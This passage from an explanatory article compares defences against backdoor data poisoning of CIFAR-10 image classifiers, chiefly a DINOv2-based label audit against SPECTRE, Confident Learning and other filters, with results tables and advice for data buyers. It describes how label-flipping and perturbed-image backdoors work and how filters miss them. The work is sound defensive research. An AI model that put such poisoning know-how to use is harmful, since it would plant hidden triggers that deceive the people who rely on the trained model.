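Their SPECTRE result for trucks and deer is close to the published one, so they probably didn't compare the audit with a weak version of SPECTRE. SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, while the audit deleted about 6% of the data and produced a more accurate and safer model under both attacks. A model trained on the correct labels reaches 92.57% accuracy, so the audit recovered most of the lost accuracy.

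Dey and Islam used the neighbour check to count the images whose neighbours mostly had other labels, then deleted that many images. The audit's deletion budget therefore doesn't depend on knowing how many labels are false.

To catch at least 90% of the flips in the truck attack, SPECTRE removed 8,555 correctly labeled images, activation clustering 8,630 and spectral signatures 11,145. The prototype audit removed 69. Most of the difference between SPECTRE and the audit comes from SPECTRE's deletion rule rather than a poor ranking. SPECTRE ranks images within each class, and the defender has to delete some from every class because they don't know which one the attacker chose. This meant deleting 10,000 images when only 1,500 were flipped, so at least 8,500 correctly labeled images would have been lost even if SPECTRE had caught every flip, and it missed only 55.

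SPECTRE performs much better when it is given the class to search. When Dey and Islam gave it the class in the dog attack, it caught 82.8% of the flips and wrongly flagged 1,739 correct images, compared with 90% and 2,082 for the audit. They point out that a defender wouldn't normally know which class to search.

Label counts might help an owner detect the poisoning in some cases. The truck attack leaves more than 6,000 images labelled "deer" and fewer than 4,000 labelled "truck", instead of 5,000 each. An owner who knew roughly how many of each to expect would notice, but the owner of a new collection of photographs often won't know what counts to expect.

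The audit is also quick. Running all 50,000 images through DINOv2 took 8% as long as one training run. SPECTRE, by contrast, requires the defender to train one model on the poisoned data before filtering and another on the data that remains.

### Classes that look alike

Dey and Islam tested the audit on four pairs of classes. It worked best on trucks labelled as deer. For the other three pairs, the model still assigned the attacker's class to 24.6% of triggered images for cars labelled as trucks, 24.4% for cats as dogs and 24.3% for dogs as cats, compared with between 94% and 99% without a defence. Some of the remaining errors are not due to the backdoor, because even a clean model mistakes some dogs for cats.

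These classes overlap in DINOv2's features. Before running the attacks, Dey and Islam took each pair of classes and counted the images in the first class that had at least half of their neighbours in the second. There were none for trucks and deer, 72 for cars and trucks, 82 for cats and dogs, and 265 for dogs and cats. Among the last three pairs, the size of the count made no difference to the final attack success.

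A count of zero appears to predict full removal, but victims were trained for only one of the 29 CIFAR-10 class pairs with that count, out of 90 ordered pairs. The three harder pairs are among the four with the highest counts, so the audit might do better on a typical pair. An attacker who knows which audit the defender will use can weaken it considerably.

A larger concern is that CIFAR-10 is easy for DINOv2. Given labelled examples, a simple neighbour vote on DINOv2's features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.57% for the model that the audit is meant to protect. An owner in this position might do better to build the classifier on DINOv2. Dey and Islam warn that the neighbourhoods may not form for unfamiliar material such as medical scans or satellite images, which they did not test.

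*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) applies a similar idea to recordings of spoken commands instead of photographs. One version of its filter, which clusters features learned without labels, removed 99.7% of the poisoned recordings and 0.26% of the clean ones, and the attack's success rate fell to 5.15%. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisoned recordings and 43% of the clean ones, but the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. The attack was a conventional one with a trigger in the training data, so the result doesn't show that the filter would catch FLIP.

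### A better detection score can give a worse model

Dey and Islam also ran Confident Learning, a standard method for finding mislabelled data, on the DINOv2 features. They deleted the same number of images with each method, so the results depend only on which images each method chose.

| Method | AUROC, dog to cat | Average precision, dog to cat | Attack success, dog to cat | Average precision, truck to deer | Attack success, truck to deer |
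|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% | 0.614 | 8.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% | 0.584 | 51.3% |
| Prototypes | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% | 0.976 | 0.2% |

For dogs and cats, the prototype audit has the lowest AUROC but leaves the safest model. AUROC is misleading because it covers the whole ranking, while the defender only deletes images near the top. Suppose an audit ranked 2,000 correct images above all 1,500 flips and the other 46,500 correct images below them. Its AUROC would be 46,500/48,500, or 0.959, the same as Confident Learning's, but a defender who deleted the top 2,000 images would catch no flips.

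Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking, and it correctly picks out the prototype audit. But it doesn't reliably predict how much attack success remains either. In the truck attack, the neighbour check and Confident Learning have similar average precision, yet one leaves 8.6% attack success and the other 51.3%.

This may be because some flips matter much more than others. FLIP usually succeeds with only its 500 highest-scoring flips, so a filter that caught two thirds of 1,500 flips could leave most of the attack in place if it missed the strongest ones. Comparing the flips that each method missed with FLIP's ranking would test this.

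Dey and Islam give more examples where a slightly better score led to a slightly worse model, but attack success differs by only about three points. Repeated training runs on dogs and cats varied by about as much, so the large gaps for Confident Learning are better evidence.

### Filters for perturbed images

Checking labels does little to find poisons that are perturbed images with correct labels. Filters that look for unusual features have had mixed results. Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter on their gradient-matched images, with 2,000 poisons on CIFAR-10. When the filter deleted 500 images, 248 were poisons, compared with the 200 expected from random deletion. When it deleted 1,000, 467 were poisons, compared with an expected 400, which left more than three quarters of the poisons in the data.

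Dao and colleagues tested 15 defences from four families against their attacks with physical triggers, and most failed. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE found some of the perturbed images, but often deleted many clean ones too. Because poisons are so rare, even a low false-alarm rate can remove more clean images than there are poisons. In the tennis-ball attack, 27 of roughly 11,700 training images were poisoned, so a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images would delete about 117 of them.

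Catching most of the poisoned data may not stop the attack. In earlier experiments on faces, the same group found that several filters detected a large share of the perturbed images, but the attack still worked on the retrained model. They concluded that a few of the images cause most of the attack's effect.

The other defence that worked well was neural attention distillation, which repairs the model instead of cleaning the data. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on a small set of trusted images, then trains the suspect model to respond to the same parts of each image as the copy does. The defender doesn't need to find the poisons, but does need some images they know are clean.

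Tests that examine the model's inputs did poorly in the earlier face experiments, either missing people who wore the trigger or flagging too many ordinary photographs. Some of these tests assume the trigger is a small fixed pattern that determines the model's answer whatever else is in the picture. That assumption fails for a pair of sunglasses that works as a trigger only on one person's face.

### What a data buyer can do

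Someone who buys labels can start by having a trusted person relabel a random sample. If 3% of the labels were flipped, a sample of 300 images would contain about nine false labels. In the truck attack, at least two thirds of the flips are trucks labelled "deer". Honest workers would rarely make that mistake, so even a few cases should raise suspicion. Dogs labelled as cats would look much more like ordinary errors.

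An audit with a model like DINOv2 speeds up relabelling by narrowing down which images to check. In the truck attack, the 1,419 most suspicious images included 90% of the flipped labels. Finding the same share in the dog attack would mean checking 3,432 images, which would take just under five hours at five seconds each. The buyer can then correct the false labels and keep the images. Dey and Islam tested only deletion but suggest relabelling as a next step.

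The buyer should then retrain the model and measure its accuracy for each class on test images whose labels they trust. Deleting 6% of a correctly labelled dataset does not normally make a model noticeably more accurate, so a rise of nearly three points, as in the truck attack, is a strong sign that many of the deleted labels were wrong.

Normal accuracy doesn't mean the backdoor is gone. After the audit in the dog attack, clean accuracy was within a percentage point of normal, but the trigger still worked about a quarter of the time. The buyer can't measure attack success directly because they don't know the trigger. But they can compare audits by planting a backdoor with their own trigger in a copy of the data, running each audit on it, and checking how often that trigger still works after retraining.
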